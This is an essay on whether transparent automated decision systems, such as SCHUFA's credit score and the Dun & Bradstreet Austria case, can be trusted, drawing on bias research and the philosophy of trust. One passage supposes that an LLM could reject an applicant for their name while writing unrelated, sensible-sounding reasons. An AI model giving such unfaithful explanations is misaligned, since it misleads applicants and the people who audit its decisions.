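# Whether AI systems that make decisions transparently can be trusted

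## The question and its terms

A decision system is software that scores, ranks or decides about people, whether or not a person signs off the result. Banks use such systems to judge borrowers, employers to sort applicants, and welfare offices and courts to estimate risk. Supporters hope the systems can replace the judgement of prejudiced officials, and many add the condition of transparency, meaning that people should be able to see how the system reached its decision. Some participants in the study *In AI We Trust?* (2019) accepted a decision by an AI as long as the process was transparent. One of them expected a judge with the final say to bring a lot of personal bias into the decision. The question is whether seeing how a system decides gives anyone good reason to trust it, since the people looking have biases too and the system learned from data that people produced.

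An Austrian case shows how little an applicant may be able to check. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too weak. When CK asked for the logic behind the rating, the company sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Vienna court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was false. The information sent to CK indicated that her credit was very good, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

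CK could check whether the company had her address right, but not whether equal weighting had produced her rating. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. With that information, she could recalculate her rating. To find out whether the company had used that formula on her, she would also need other people's results, because a single score fits many formulas. Richard de la Tour (2024), an Advocate General (an adviser who proposes a ruling to the judges), reports in his *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* opinion that the expert asked for at least 25 comparable profiles from the same period, with names attached.

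Those people have privacy rights, and the company claimed that its formula was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". If a company objects that the information contains secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. So CK may not see the decisive check herself, and she then depends on whoever carries it out.

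### From past records to a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, has a simpler system to examine. It holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score that it wants consumers to be able to understand.

The builders of such a system start with past records of who borrowed, who ordered on account, and who paid. They choose a target from these records, which is the quantity the model will predict. For a credit score, the target is whether someone will pay their bills. This is close to what a lender wants to know but not the same, since a person who missed a phone bill during a dispute may still repay a loan. The builders then choose the inputs, which are the facts about each person that the model may use. The model is the rule that turns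 the inputs into a number, called the score.

SCHUFA's model is a table that assigns points for each of twelve criteria, and SCHUFA gives the scale as 100 to 999. On the criterion for payment defaults, the law firm PwC Legal reports 264 points for a clean record, 100 immediately after someone settles a default, 135 a year later and 152 after two years. Someone who has just settled a default therefore scores 164 points less than a person with a clean record who matches them on the other eleven criteria, and 112 points less after two years. SCHUFA calculates no score for someone with an unsettled default.

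The bank or phone company that uses a score sets the threshold below which it refuses people, and an employee may then sign off the result. The employee may have reviewed the case carefully or just clicked to approve it. Under EU law, the sign-off is not always decisive. In a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, which Richard de la Tour summarises, the Court of Justice held that producing the score already counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

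### Right and wrong decisions

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a contract and 100 of them would fail to pay. The system refuses 160.

| | Would not pay | Would pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Accepted | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system is meant to detect non-payers, so each refusal counts as a "positive". Of its 160 refusals, 70 are correct (true positives) and 90 are wrong (false positives). Of the 840 people it accepts, 810 would pay (true negatives) and 30 would not (false negatives). The base rate, the share of the whole group who would fail to pay, is 10 percent. The false positive rate, the share of good payers whom the system wrongly flags, is 90 out of 900, also 10 percent. A refused applicant may care more about the share of refused people who would have paid, which is 90 out of 160, or 56 percent. The system decides 880 of the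 1,000 cases correctly, but accepting everybody would have been correct in 900.

If the company lowers its threshold so that it refuses only 50 of the non-payers and 36 of the good payers, wrongful refusals fall from 90 to 36 and unpaid contracts rise from 30 to 50. Nothing in the records settles which outcome is better. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the same point about science in 1953, as Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*. He argued that evidence always leaves some chance of error, so anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis must judge how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug, for example, weighs deaths from side effects against deaths among patients who never receive it. Choosing a threshold involves the same kind of judgement, even when nobody has written it down.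 With two groups of applicants, some fair-sounding demands on these rates also conflict with each other when the groups' base rates differ.

In real life the company cannot fill in the top row of the table. It learns which accepted applicants failed to pay, but never which refused applicants would have paid. CK is one of either the 70 or the 90, and the company cannot tell which from her payment record, because she never got the contract.

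### What "transparent" can mean

Publishing the code and data discloses the most, but it mainly helps experts, who can rerun the system and look for faults. Most applicants could do little with it. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the right to an explanation.

People need less effort to understand a model that is simple enough to read. SCHUFA calls its new score the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks, and people can add up the points by hand. Even so, consumers brought complaints to advice centres between March and May 2026. One could not tell which factors had changed his rating or how to improve it. Another asked for a review and was told only that the score was correct and could not be changed. vzbv warns that these selected case reports don't show how common such problems are, but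 they do show that someone can know their points and still have no way to contest them.

Companies do not all use the same SCHUFA score. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that around 25 percent of companies had switched from its older industry scores, with about 50 percent expected by the end of 2026. Reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found other models in use alongside the readable one, including a separate score for mortgages, according to Hesse (2026) in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. SCHUFA rejected the charge of opacity, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports. The law is still changing. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four disputes over how fully SCHUFA must explain its scoring back to a court in Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft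 über Schufa-Score* (2026). Since 20 November, the bureau has had to disclose what influences its score most, according to Schaaf (2026) in *Schufa*.

When a model is too complex to read, its operator can add an explanation afterwards, such as "equal weighting". The Court of Justice suggested a more useful kind, which tells the applicant how far different data would have changed the result. This is easy with SCHUFA's points, because the applicant can be told that the score would be 164 points higher without the default settled yesterday. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that really produced the decision, which CK's apparently did not. Yet even a faithful explanation can leave the applicant's main complaint unanswered. An applicant who learns that the default lowered the score by 164 points may reasonably ask why it should count for so much.

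Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, add a form of transparency that looks much more like a human official's. An LLM can read an application and write a judgement with reasons in ordinary prose. But the model generates those reasons too, and they may not be what led to the judgement. An LLM could reject an applicant because of their name but write a sensible paragraph about their work experience, and a reader could not tell from the paragraph alone.

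### What "objective" can mean

Objectivity means that a judgement is free from the judge's own interests and prejudices. Reiss and Sprenger's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes several ideals that this definition covers. A decision system can meet one of them while failing another.

Accuracy about the facts, the ideal that the table measures, means that the people flagged as non-payers really would not pay. Consistency means that similar cases get similar results whoever handles the file. SCHUFA's points are consistent almost by construction, as is any fixed rule, even an arbitrary one. Neutrality between values would mean that the system favours nobody's view of what matters. This is hard to achieve because whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to avoid one unpaid contract.

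Checking accuracy raises an old problem about instruments. The makers of early thermometers had to assume how a fluid expands as it warms, but they could test that assumption only with a thermometer they already knew to be accurate. According to the historian Hasok Chang, they got around this by comparing types of thermometer and choosing the air thermometer, because its readings agreed best. This gave them a reliable instrument but did not prove that it measured the true temperature. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that experiments in general face such a regress, and that scientists' interests and careers help to end it. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replies that scientists can settle these disputes by reasoned judgement, using calibration and eliminating known errors. The same disagreement arises when people with their own biases test a decision system for bias.

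### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work. Trust also involves vulnerability to another's competence and good will. Carolyn McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, takes the standard test of the difference from the philosopher Annette Baier: misplaced trust can end in betrayal, whereas mere reliance ends in disappointment, as when an alarm clock fails to ring. Philosophers disagree about what exactly trust adds to reliance. On Karen Jones's view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* presents it, people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, including firms and government bodies.

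For CK, this means that she could choose whether to rely on the scoring model, whereas she could trust Dun & Bradstreet and be betrayed by it. McLeod also notes that, past a certain point, monitoring someone more means trusting them less. Transparency might then reduce the need for trust, provided that it really lets people monitor.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 conference papers, describes two uses of "trustworthiness" in the literature, one for a property of the system and the other for people's perception of it. A clear explanation may well lead people to trust a system more without making it more deserving of trust.

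### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

Biallo (2026), a German consumer finance guide, reports SCHUFA's statement that age, origin, sex and name do not enter the score. If so, a 22-year-old and a 60-year-old with identical records get the same score, but their records are rarely identical. The vzbv quotes the case of a 22-year-old who complained to a consumer advice centre that his score was lower because of short contracts, a short time at one address and no credit history, all of which come with being young. Such inputs are proxies for age, permitted facts that carry information about a forbidden one.

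Unequal treatment means applying a different rule, or using the forbidden fact itself. Unequal outcomes can arise under a single rule. A common measure of them is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a lender accepted 50 percent of applicants under 25 and 80 percent of the most accepted age group, the ratio would be 0.63. US guidance treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but a low ratio does not by itself establish discriminatory bias. Discriminatory bias here means systematically disadvantaging a group in a way that the purpose of the decision does not justify. If short histories predict missed payments, the lender has at least the start of a justification. The 22-year-old denies that they do in his case, and the readable points cannot show whether he is right.

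### The sceptical argument

With these terms the doubt about transparent machines can take the form of an argument:

1. Handing a decision over to a system safely requires grounds for thinking the system objective.
2. Transparency shows the reasons for a decision. It does not show that they are objective.
3. People lack an unbiased standpoint from which to judge whether the reasons are objective.
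4. The system learned from people, so it may have learned their biases.
5. So what remains is trust in the system and its makers.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, since anyone can read SCHUFA's points and people still dispute them. Premise 3 depends on which sense of objectivity is meant. Even a biased person can test consistency by submitting the same file twice under different names and comparing the answers. Accuracy is harder to test because of the missing row in the table, and there may be no standpoint from which to judge neutrality between values. Premise 3 is also in tension with premise 4. Anyone who finds a bias in a system has used some standard to find it, so if people could not recognise objectivity at all, much of the evidence for premise 4 would be lost. They would also be equally unable to vouch for the human official whom the system replaces. The step to 5 further assumes that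 no outsider could supply the missing grounds by testing the system. If Jones is right about machinery, the trust in question is trust in the makers, and people only rely on the system.

Those who argue for machine decisions accept premise 1 but deny premise 3, arguing that people with biases of their own can still measure error and inconsistency. Those who argue that transparency cannot replace trust accept all four premises and rely mostly on 2 and 3. Those who argue that decision systems reproduce discrimination rely on premise 4. They have to reject the strongest reading of premise 3, because their evidence consists of biases that people have detected.

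## The case that machines can be more objective than people

Supporters of machine decisions start with research in psychology, law and statistics, which has found that human decisions depend heavily on who makes them and that the people making them seldom notice. That is a reason to want an alternative to an official's judgement. But people also have to check the machine, and it learned from records of what people did earlier, so the evidence against human objectivity is also a reason to doubt the machine's objectivity.

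### One courthouse, two judges

In the United States, a clerk assigns each asylum case to a judge at random, which comes close to an experiment on human judgement. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, from TRAC, a nonprofit project that collects data on US federal enforcement, compares this to a drug trial with judges in place of drugs. Over many cases, every judge in a courthouse should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so if their grant rates still differ, the merits of the cases cannot be the reason.

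Immigration judges differ enormously in how often they grant asylum. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 judges over four and a half years. Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5 percent chance of asylum before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building. Asylum officers, who hear many claims before any court does, varied too. In one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from zero to 68 percent, depending on the officer. The chance of success also correlated with the judge's gender and earlier career.

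Nobody knows which of the Colombians qualified for asylum, but we can still infer something about the judges' accuracy from their grant rates. Suppose both Miami judges had ruled on the same 100 people, and one granted 5 claims while the other granted 88. They would disagree about at least 83 people. If each claim has a right answer, one judge is wrong in every disagreement, so together they would make at least 83 mistakes, and one of them would make at least 42. Someone with no opinion about Colombian asylum could work this out, which counts against premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that people lack an unbiased standpoint from which to judge objectivity. However, the calculation doesn't identify the worse judge, and it can miss many disagreements, since two judges who each grant half their cases might disagree about every one.

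The gaps between judges persisted. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) reports that denial rates in San Francisco ranged from 1.3 percent for one judge to 91.6 percent for another over the six years to September 2024. This comparison is less controlled than the Miami one because it mixes nationalities.

The overall rate at which judges granted asylum then fell from 38.2 percent in August 2024 to 19.2 percent a year later, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). By June 2026 it was 5.5 percent, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Over two fiscal years, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, out of a bench that had numbered 735. Of 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters also denied a larger share at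 the end than at the beginning, by 33 percentage points on average. TRAC cautions that policy and the types of cases on a judge's docket also shape these rates.

Two judges who each grant 5.5 percent of claims can disagree on at most 11 percent of them, so the courts have probably become far more consistent. Few people would accept that alone as evidence that the courts have become more accurate. A fixed rule would likewise stop outcomes in Miami from depending on the judge, whether it granted 5 percent of claims or 88 percent, but that wouldn't show that its decisions were accurate.

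### People who find themselves objective

An official who noticed their own bias could try to correct for it. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross tested whether people notice their own biases. They asked 24 Stanford students to rate, on a nine-point scale, how strongly they and the average American showed eight known biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

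Students at a selective university might be right to think they are more careful than the average American. When 30 other students compared themselves with their classmates instead, the gap shrank to 5.05 against 5.85 but remained. It disappeared for procrastination and fear of public speaking, which people can hardly overlook in themselves. If vanity alone explained the gap, it should have appeared for those failings too. A further survey of 76 airport travellers could not fully separate vanity from ignorance, because the biases people tend not to notice were mostly also the embarrassing ones.

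In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on traits such as dependability and selfishness. The researchers then told them that 70 to 80 percent of people do this, and asked how the most objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said the measures would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves. Some of the others were surely right, but if the 91 were typical Stanford students, only about 45 of them could be above the middle, so at least 34 of the 79 had overrated themselves. Even if these included all 19 who admitted bias, another 15 overrated themselves and denied it.

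Pronin's *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2007) traces this blind spot to two habits besides the wish to look good. People search their own thoughts for signs of bias and find none, because bias mostly works outside awareness. They also assume they see things as they are, so anyone who disagrees looks biased to them. If this is right, an official's sincere assurance that they have set prejudice aside is very weak evidence that they have.

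Feeling objective may even make people more biased. In *I Think It, Therefore It's True*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2007) asked participants questions that invited them to call themselves objective, then had them judge job applicants. These participants discriminated more against women. The increase appeared among those who held strong gender stereotypes and those whom the experimenters had subtly reminded of such stereotypes. Uhlmann and Cohen argue that people who think of themselves as objective trust whatever comes to mind, including the stereotype.

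Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014), in *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, tried the idea on age, with 1,590 online volunteers. Each volunteer rated one applicant for a marketing job at a trendy company. The applicant was 31 in some versions of the file and 54 in others. Some volunteers first answered questions about how objective they were, some first answered questions about whether they might occasionally be biased, and the rest went straight to the applicant. The average ratings, on a six-point scale, were:

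| Questions before the decision | Applicant aged 31 | Applicant aged 54 |
|---|---|---|
| About being objective | 4.23 | 3.95 |
| About being biased | 4.18 | 3.97 |
| None | 4.00 | 4.07 |

Asking people to consider their biases backfired about as much as asking them to affirm their objectivity. Lindner and colleagues think both sets of questions strengthened the volunteers' belief in their own objectivity, since 96 percent agreed at least slightly that they were objective and only 47 percent that they could be biased. That explanation is shaky because volunteers who answered the objectivity questions before the decision rated themselves no more objective than those who answered afterwards. The differences are also small, and the decisions didn't affect anyone's job.

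Half the volunteers also saw a sentence reminding them that the law forbids discrimination by age, among other grounds. The reminder made them slightly more favorable to both applicants but did not change the age gap. Yet they reported giving less weight to age and more to expertise. An employer who read only those reports would have concluded that the reminder had reduced age bias.

### Honest analysts, different answers

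People also disagree for reasons other than prejudice and self-regard. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same records on 2,053 professional footballers and the 3,147 referees they had played under, and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. An auditor faces much the same task when asked whether a decision system is biased.

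The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31 percent higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, nine did not, and none found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Neither the analysts' expertise, their earlier beliefs about referees, nor their ratings of each other's work readily explained the spread. The teams had made different but defensible choices. Some adjusted for a player's position, others for height or league, and the 29 teams used 21 different combinations of such factors.

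The full range makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The estimate of 2.93 had a margin of error from 0.11 to 78.66, so it was almost uninformative. Of the 29 estimates, 26 lay between 0.89 and 1.48, and 27 were above 1. A football association that read all of them would have good grounds for looking into its referees. If it had hired only one team, it would have had roughly a one in three chance of hearing that there was no clear effect.

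Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, found less agreement on a vaguer question. They gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration. Of the 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not test it. Differences in 107 recorded analytical choices, and in the researchers' skills and attitudes, explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the numerical results.

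Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. The data offered two measures of immigration and six of support for policies on matters as different as pensions, housing and jobs, so some conflicting answers may have been correct answers to different questions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem to suit it. Engzell's point makes the teams look less contradictory, but it will not reassure anyone who has to check a decision system. The question "is it biased?" is at least as vague as the one about immigration, so people checking the same system could also end up answering different questions.

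The problem also occurs outside surveys. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the data in the same way, and their conclusions varied.

### The same people check and train the machine

All this favours machines for the decisions themselves. A fixed model gives the same file the same score in every courtroom, and showing it a statement about equal opportunity does not make its scores more favourable.

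The people who check a model may not be objective themselves. Pronin and colleagues gave 20 pairs of students a sham test of social intelligence and randomly assigned one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid than the other student did. The average ratings in those pairs were 4.53 and 2.13 on a seven-point scale. Because the scores were random, they gave no evidence of whether the test was good. Applicants whom a scoring system accepts or refuses are in a similar position when someone asks them whether the system is sound.

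The students in those 15 pairs also thought that the score had influenced their partner's verdict more than their own. Nearly all of this difference came from the students who had succeeded, who rated the influence on their failed partner at 5.00 and on themselves at 3.67. The students who had failed saw about as much bias in themselves as in their partner. The groups were small, but the pattern is plausible outside the laboratory. A complaint from someone who did badly looks like resentment to those who did well, and the people who run a scoring system have usually done well under it.

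Many models also learn from people's past decisions. Suppose the two Miami judges rank claims in the same order and differ only in how strong a claim must be to succeed, and a court trains a model on an equal number of decisions from each. The model learns that the strongest 5 percent of claims always succeed, the weakest 12 percent always fail, and the 83 percent in between succeed half the time. It will treat similar files alike, which the judges did not. But the records don't show whether claims in the middle 83 percent should succeed, so whoever sets the model's threshold decides those cases.

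Pooling the judges' decisions partly cancels out quirks that differ from judge to judge, but a prejudice they share stays in the data. If both judges disbelieved applicants who arrived without documents, the model would learn to refuse such applicants more reliably than either judge. The model's decisions would also depend on the date of its records. A model trained on the asylum decisions of 2021 and one trained on those of 2026 would probably treat the same applicant very differently, though both would match their records.

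The builders also make choices. Like each of the 73 teams, a company's data scientists choose one of many defensible ways to analyze the data, and the company then applies the result to everybody.

### Rerunning a decision

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) accepts that models can discriminate, but argues that discrimination is easier to find in a model than in a person.

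Discrimination by a person is difficult to prove. Suppose a manager rejects a woman and cites her lack of experience. The manager may be lying, or may be sincere and mistaken. Nobody can rerun the original decision with a man's name on the same file. Researchers can run a correspondence test, sending employers matched applications that differ only in a cue such as the name and comparing the responses. This can reveal discrimination across a labour market, but it rarely settles why a particular manager rejected a particular applicant.

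Investigators can test a model on the same case as often as they like. They can resubmit a woman's job application with only her sex changed and see whether her score changes, then do the same with every application the employer has received. If 40 of 1,000 decisions change, there is little doubt that the applicant's sex affected those decisions.

The football analysts had no such test. They disagreed largely about what to hold constant when comparing dark-skinned and light-skinned players, because they could not replay a match with a different player making the same tackle. Rerunning a model with one input changed holds everything else constant, which removes much of the room for disagreement, honest or dishonest.

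Rerunning a model with one fact changed does not remove all doubt about whether it discriminates, because someone has to decide what changing that fact involves. If the investigator changes the name on a file but leaves in a women's college and a women's football team, those details still indicate the person's gender. Rerunning also misses unequal outcomes that arise when the same rule applies to everyone, as when a short credit history lowers a young person's SCHUFA credit score.

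For such cases, Kleinberg and colleagues look at the choices people made when they built the system. They distinguish the "screener", the model that scores applicants, from the "trainer", the procedure that produces the screener from past data. To run the trainer, the builders have to specify a target, a set of inputs and a collection of past cases. A human manager also has some idea of what makes a good employee, but that idea is seldom precise enough to examine.

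Suppose a firm trains a model to find good salespeople, using managers' ratings as the target. If managers rate women lower than men who sell the same amount, the model will learn to do the same. An investigator who has the data can retrain it on sales figures and see how many more women it selects. The investigator can also remove a suspect input and measure how much accuracy falls and how much the gap between the groups narrows. This might show that the firm could halve the gap if it accepted a few more bad hires. Kleinberg and colleagues see making such trade-offs visible as an advantage of using a model. Someone still has to decide whether to accept the trade-off, and the many-analysts studies suggest that different investigators would measure it differently.

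An investigator can do all of this without understanding the model's inner workings, so the argument also covers models too complex to interpret. It partly avoids premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that transparency shows the reasons for a decision without showing that they are objective. The investigator tests the decisions themselves and so does not have to trust any stated reasons.

Kleinberg and colleagues claim these benefits only where the law makes firms keep the training data, the target, the candidate inputs and the finished model, and open them to examination. A firm that has deleted these records is no easier to examine than the manager. CK, the Austrian whom a phone company refused as a customer, had a right to an explanation but still could not rerun her own case. A large language model can give different answers to the same application on different runs, and providers replace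 one version with another. The records must therefore also include the exact version and its settings, and an investigator has to run each file many times.

Even when the condition holds, the argument shows only that people can detect a model's discrimination. Determining how much the model discriminates compared with the people it replaces requires measurement.

### Asking more of machines than of people

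In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues suspect that critics hold machines to a standard no human official meets. An official who refuses a loan explains the decision by citing beliefs and aims. The official might say that the applicant seemed unlikely to repay and the bank wants its money back. Nobody demands to know how the official's brain produced the decision. Psychologists have also found that people often do not know why they made a decision, as with the volunteers who changed their explanation of a hiring decision without changing the decision.

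Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an explanation of a machine's decision should resemble the reasons people give each other. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour through beliefs and goals. They argue that rules requiring a description of a system's internal architecture may set a higher standard than is useful. The EU Court of Justice came close to this view in CK's case, when it required an intelligible explanation.

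Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend the double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that in some situations, including in automated transport, people should demand more transparency from algorithms than from each other. Driving shows why this is reasonable. When a driver explains that she braked because she saw a child, listeners know roughly how human eyesight works and can guess what she would do next time. A vision system may respond to patterns that no person would notice, so an engineer could understand the explanation "It took the object for a pedestrian" and still have almost no idea how the system would classify the next object.

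Scale is another reason to ask more of machines than of judges. A harsh judge in Miami affects the applicants in one courtroom, and some of them can appeal to someone with different leanings. If one model had decided all 140,000 cases in the asylum study, a single mistaken assumption could have affected every one of them. People also accept thin explanations from judges partly because nobody can look inside a judge's head, and that excuse does not apply to software whose owner could open it to inspection.

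The double standard can therefore be defended as a rule about what to demand of machines, but not as a reason for preferring people, because premises 2 and 3 of the sceptical argument apply to the official as much as to the software. Someone has to decide asylum claims, and a sceptic who rejects the machine on these grounds alone would have to reject the judge too. But Zerilli and colleagues' comparison extends the sceptic's conclusion, that only trust remains, to human decisions rather than refuting it.

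### Objectivity without an unbiased person

The philosopher Helen Longino answers premise 3 without requiring anyone to be unbiased. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and that people's values can enter through those assumptions. In the study of human origins, for example, researchers who assumed that hunting by men had driven human evolution interpreted chipped stones as hunting tools. Others, who assumed that gathering by women had driven it, interpreted the same stones as tools for preparing plants. The stones alone could not show which interpretation was right. Researchers who share an assumption find it hard to notice, but a colleague who does not share it can point it out.

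On this view, objectivity belongs to a community and comes in degrees. A community is more objective if it has public places for criticism and its members change their minds in response. It also needs shared standards that critics can appeal to, and authority must be equal enough that critics without status get a hearing.

The psychological evidence fits this quite well. People who overlook their own biases are good at finding other people's, so they may do better by checking one another than by examining themselves. Something like this happened among the football analysts, who found a flaw in some of their analyses without anyone having to be free of bias. When the teams compared their work, the leader of one noticed that adjusting for a player's league and club might explain why some teams had found no effect. The data recorded only the player's current club, which might not be the club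 he was playing for when he got the red card. The organisers asked the ten teams that had made this adjustment to rerun their analyses without it, and let each team decide which version to keep.

Criticism also had limits in these studies. The range from 0.89 to 2.93 remained after the teams had reviewed each other's methods and debated the results. In the immigration study, teams could revise their conclusions after seeing everyone else's, but none did. Pronin and colleagues add that people are often too eager to find bias in others, so some of the criticism will be mistaken.

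Longino's account still undermines an important step in the sceptical argument, because people who each have biases may be able to find them together. They can still miss assumptions they all share, so it matters who takes part. A credit bureau whose reviewers have all had steady addresses and long payment histories may never question the points it deducts for moving house. Many decision systems also fall far short of Longino's conditions. The SCHUFA customer whose request for a review led nowhere had a place to complain, but nothing suggests that the complaint could have changed anything. CK could not even see what she wanted to criticise. Outsiders still have to trust the people who conduct such a debate, but they can ask who took part and whether the builders ever changed anything as a result.

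The historian Theodore Porter is less hopeful about why institutions adopt fixed rules. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argues that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust them, while experts with secure authority tend to prefer their own judgement. In his best-known example, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences, developed elaborate calculations of costs and benefits as rival agencies and private interests such as railways and power companies fought its projects. A published method made it harder to accuse the engineers of favouring a friend's district. Americans likewise adopted the sentencing guidelines that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues mention in the hope that punishment would depend on the offence and the offender's record instead of the judge's personality.

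Porter's history helps explain why a welfare office or a court under suspicion might want a scoring system, but it gives no reason to think the scores are right, since an office can adopt a rule because it is easy to defend. When officials answer a complaint by pointing to the score, they also shift responsibility to whoever chose the target and the threshold, often people the applicant will never meet. To that extent Porter supports the sceptic, because the applicant now has to trust the makers of the rule instead of the official.

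But a written rule gives opponents something specific to challenge. The Corps's rivals could dispute its figures in a way that nobody could have disputed an engineer's intuition. Those rivals were government agencies and large companies with their own economists and engineers, whereas a refused borrower or asylum seeker usually has nobody to redo the calculations.

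## The case that transparency leaves people trusting the system and its makers

A refused applicant who cannot redo the calculations depends on somebody who can. Sceptics think people who face a transparent system are normally in this position. These people can read what is disclosed, but they also have to believe several things they cannot confirm by reading it.

### From one check to the next

If a consumer adds up the points for SCHUFA's twelve criteria and gets the score in the letter, this shows only that the published table can produce that score. The consumer has to trust that the phone company used the table, and in 2026 many companies were still using older SCHUFA scores. CK had good reason to doubt that the "equal weighting" in her explanation had actually been used.

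The consumer also has to believe that the data are as described. The table's deduction for a recent default is reasonable only if people with recent defaults later missed more payments. The evidence for that is in other people's files, which the consumer has no right to see.

Someone has to choose a system's aim, and that choice can be wrong even if the rule and the data are in order. Predicting missed payments is a fairly uncontroversial aim for a credit score. But a welfare office that trains a model to find only claimants who receive too much has decided not to look for those who receive too little, and the model's source code will not show whether that decision was right.

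The consumer can ask others to check the system, but must then trust them. A regulator can compare the running software with the published table, but the consumer must believe that the regulator examined the right software. An auditor can inspect the records, but the company supplies them and may also pay the auditor. A board can review the system's aim, but the consumer must trust whoever appoints the board. Cryptography can prove that the disclosed model is the one that ran, so the consumer need not take that on trust, but it cannot prove that the aim was good.

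Doubts add up along such a chain. If the consumer is 95 percent confident in each of the rule, the data and the aim, their confidence in all three is about 86 percent (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), assuming the doubts are independent. A second check can reduce the doubt about any one link. If an auditor misses a false statement about the data one time in five, two independent auditors will both miss it only one time in 25. But if both auditors receive the same doctored records, their checks are not independent, and they may both miss it every time.

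The chain can therefore include good evidence, as long as the people who supply it are independent of the maker and of each other. This also changes the conclusion of the sceptical argument, because people end up trusting the checkers as well as the makers, and a checker may deserve more trust than a maker.

People also trust a chain of others when they take medicine or cross a bridge, and few conclude that they have no good reason to cross. However, a bridge fails in public, while a lender that refuses a good borrower never finds out that it made a mistake. A bad scoring system can therefore keep a good reputation for years.

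### Depending on experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that even scientists cannot avoid depending on what others know. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, so each accepted parts of the result on the word of colleagues. Hardwig concluded that laypeople can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that an expert does, and that deferring is sometimes more rational than working things out alone.

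If Hardwig is right, decision systems are not unusual in requiring people to trust somebody. A layperson still needs a reason to think the expert is competent and honest. With physicists, one reason is that they have rivals who would gain from exposing a mistake. But a credit bureau's paying customers are lenders and phone companies, and the people it scores cannot take their business elsewhere.

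In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill objected to the popular aim of increasing trust, since a fraudster's victims would have been better off trusting less. She argued that people need to be able to tell who is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, so that they trust only those people. She doubted that publishing more would achieve this. Openness makes it harder to keep secrets but does not prevent lying, and officials who expect strangers to read all their notes may write less honestly. She thought people need information they can follow and question.

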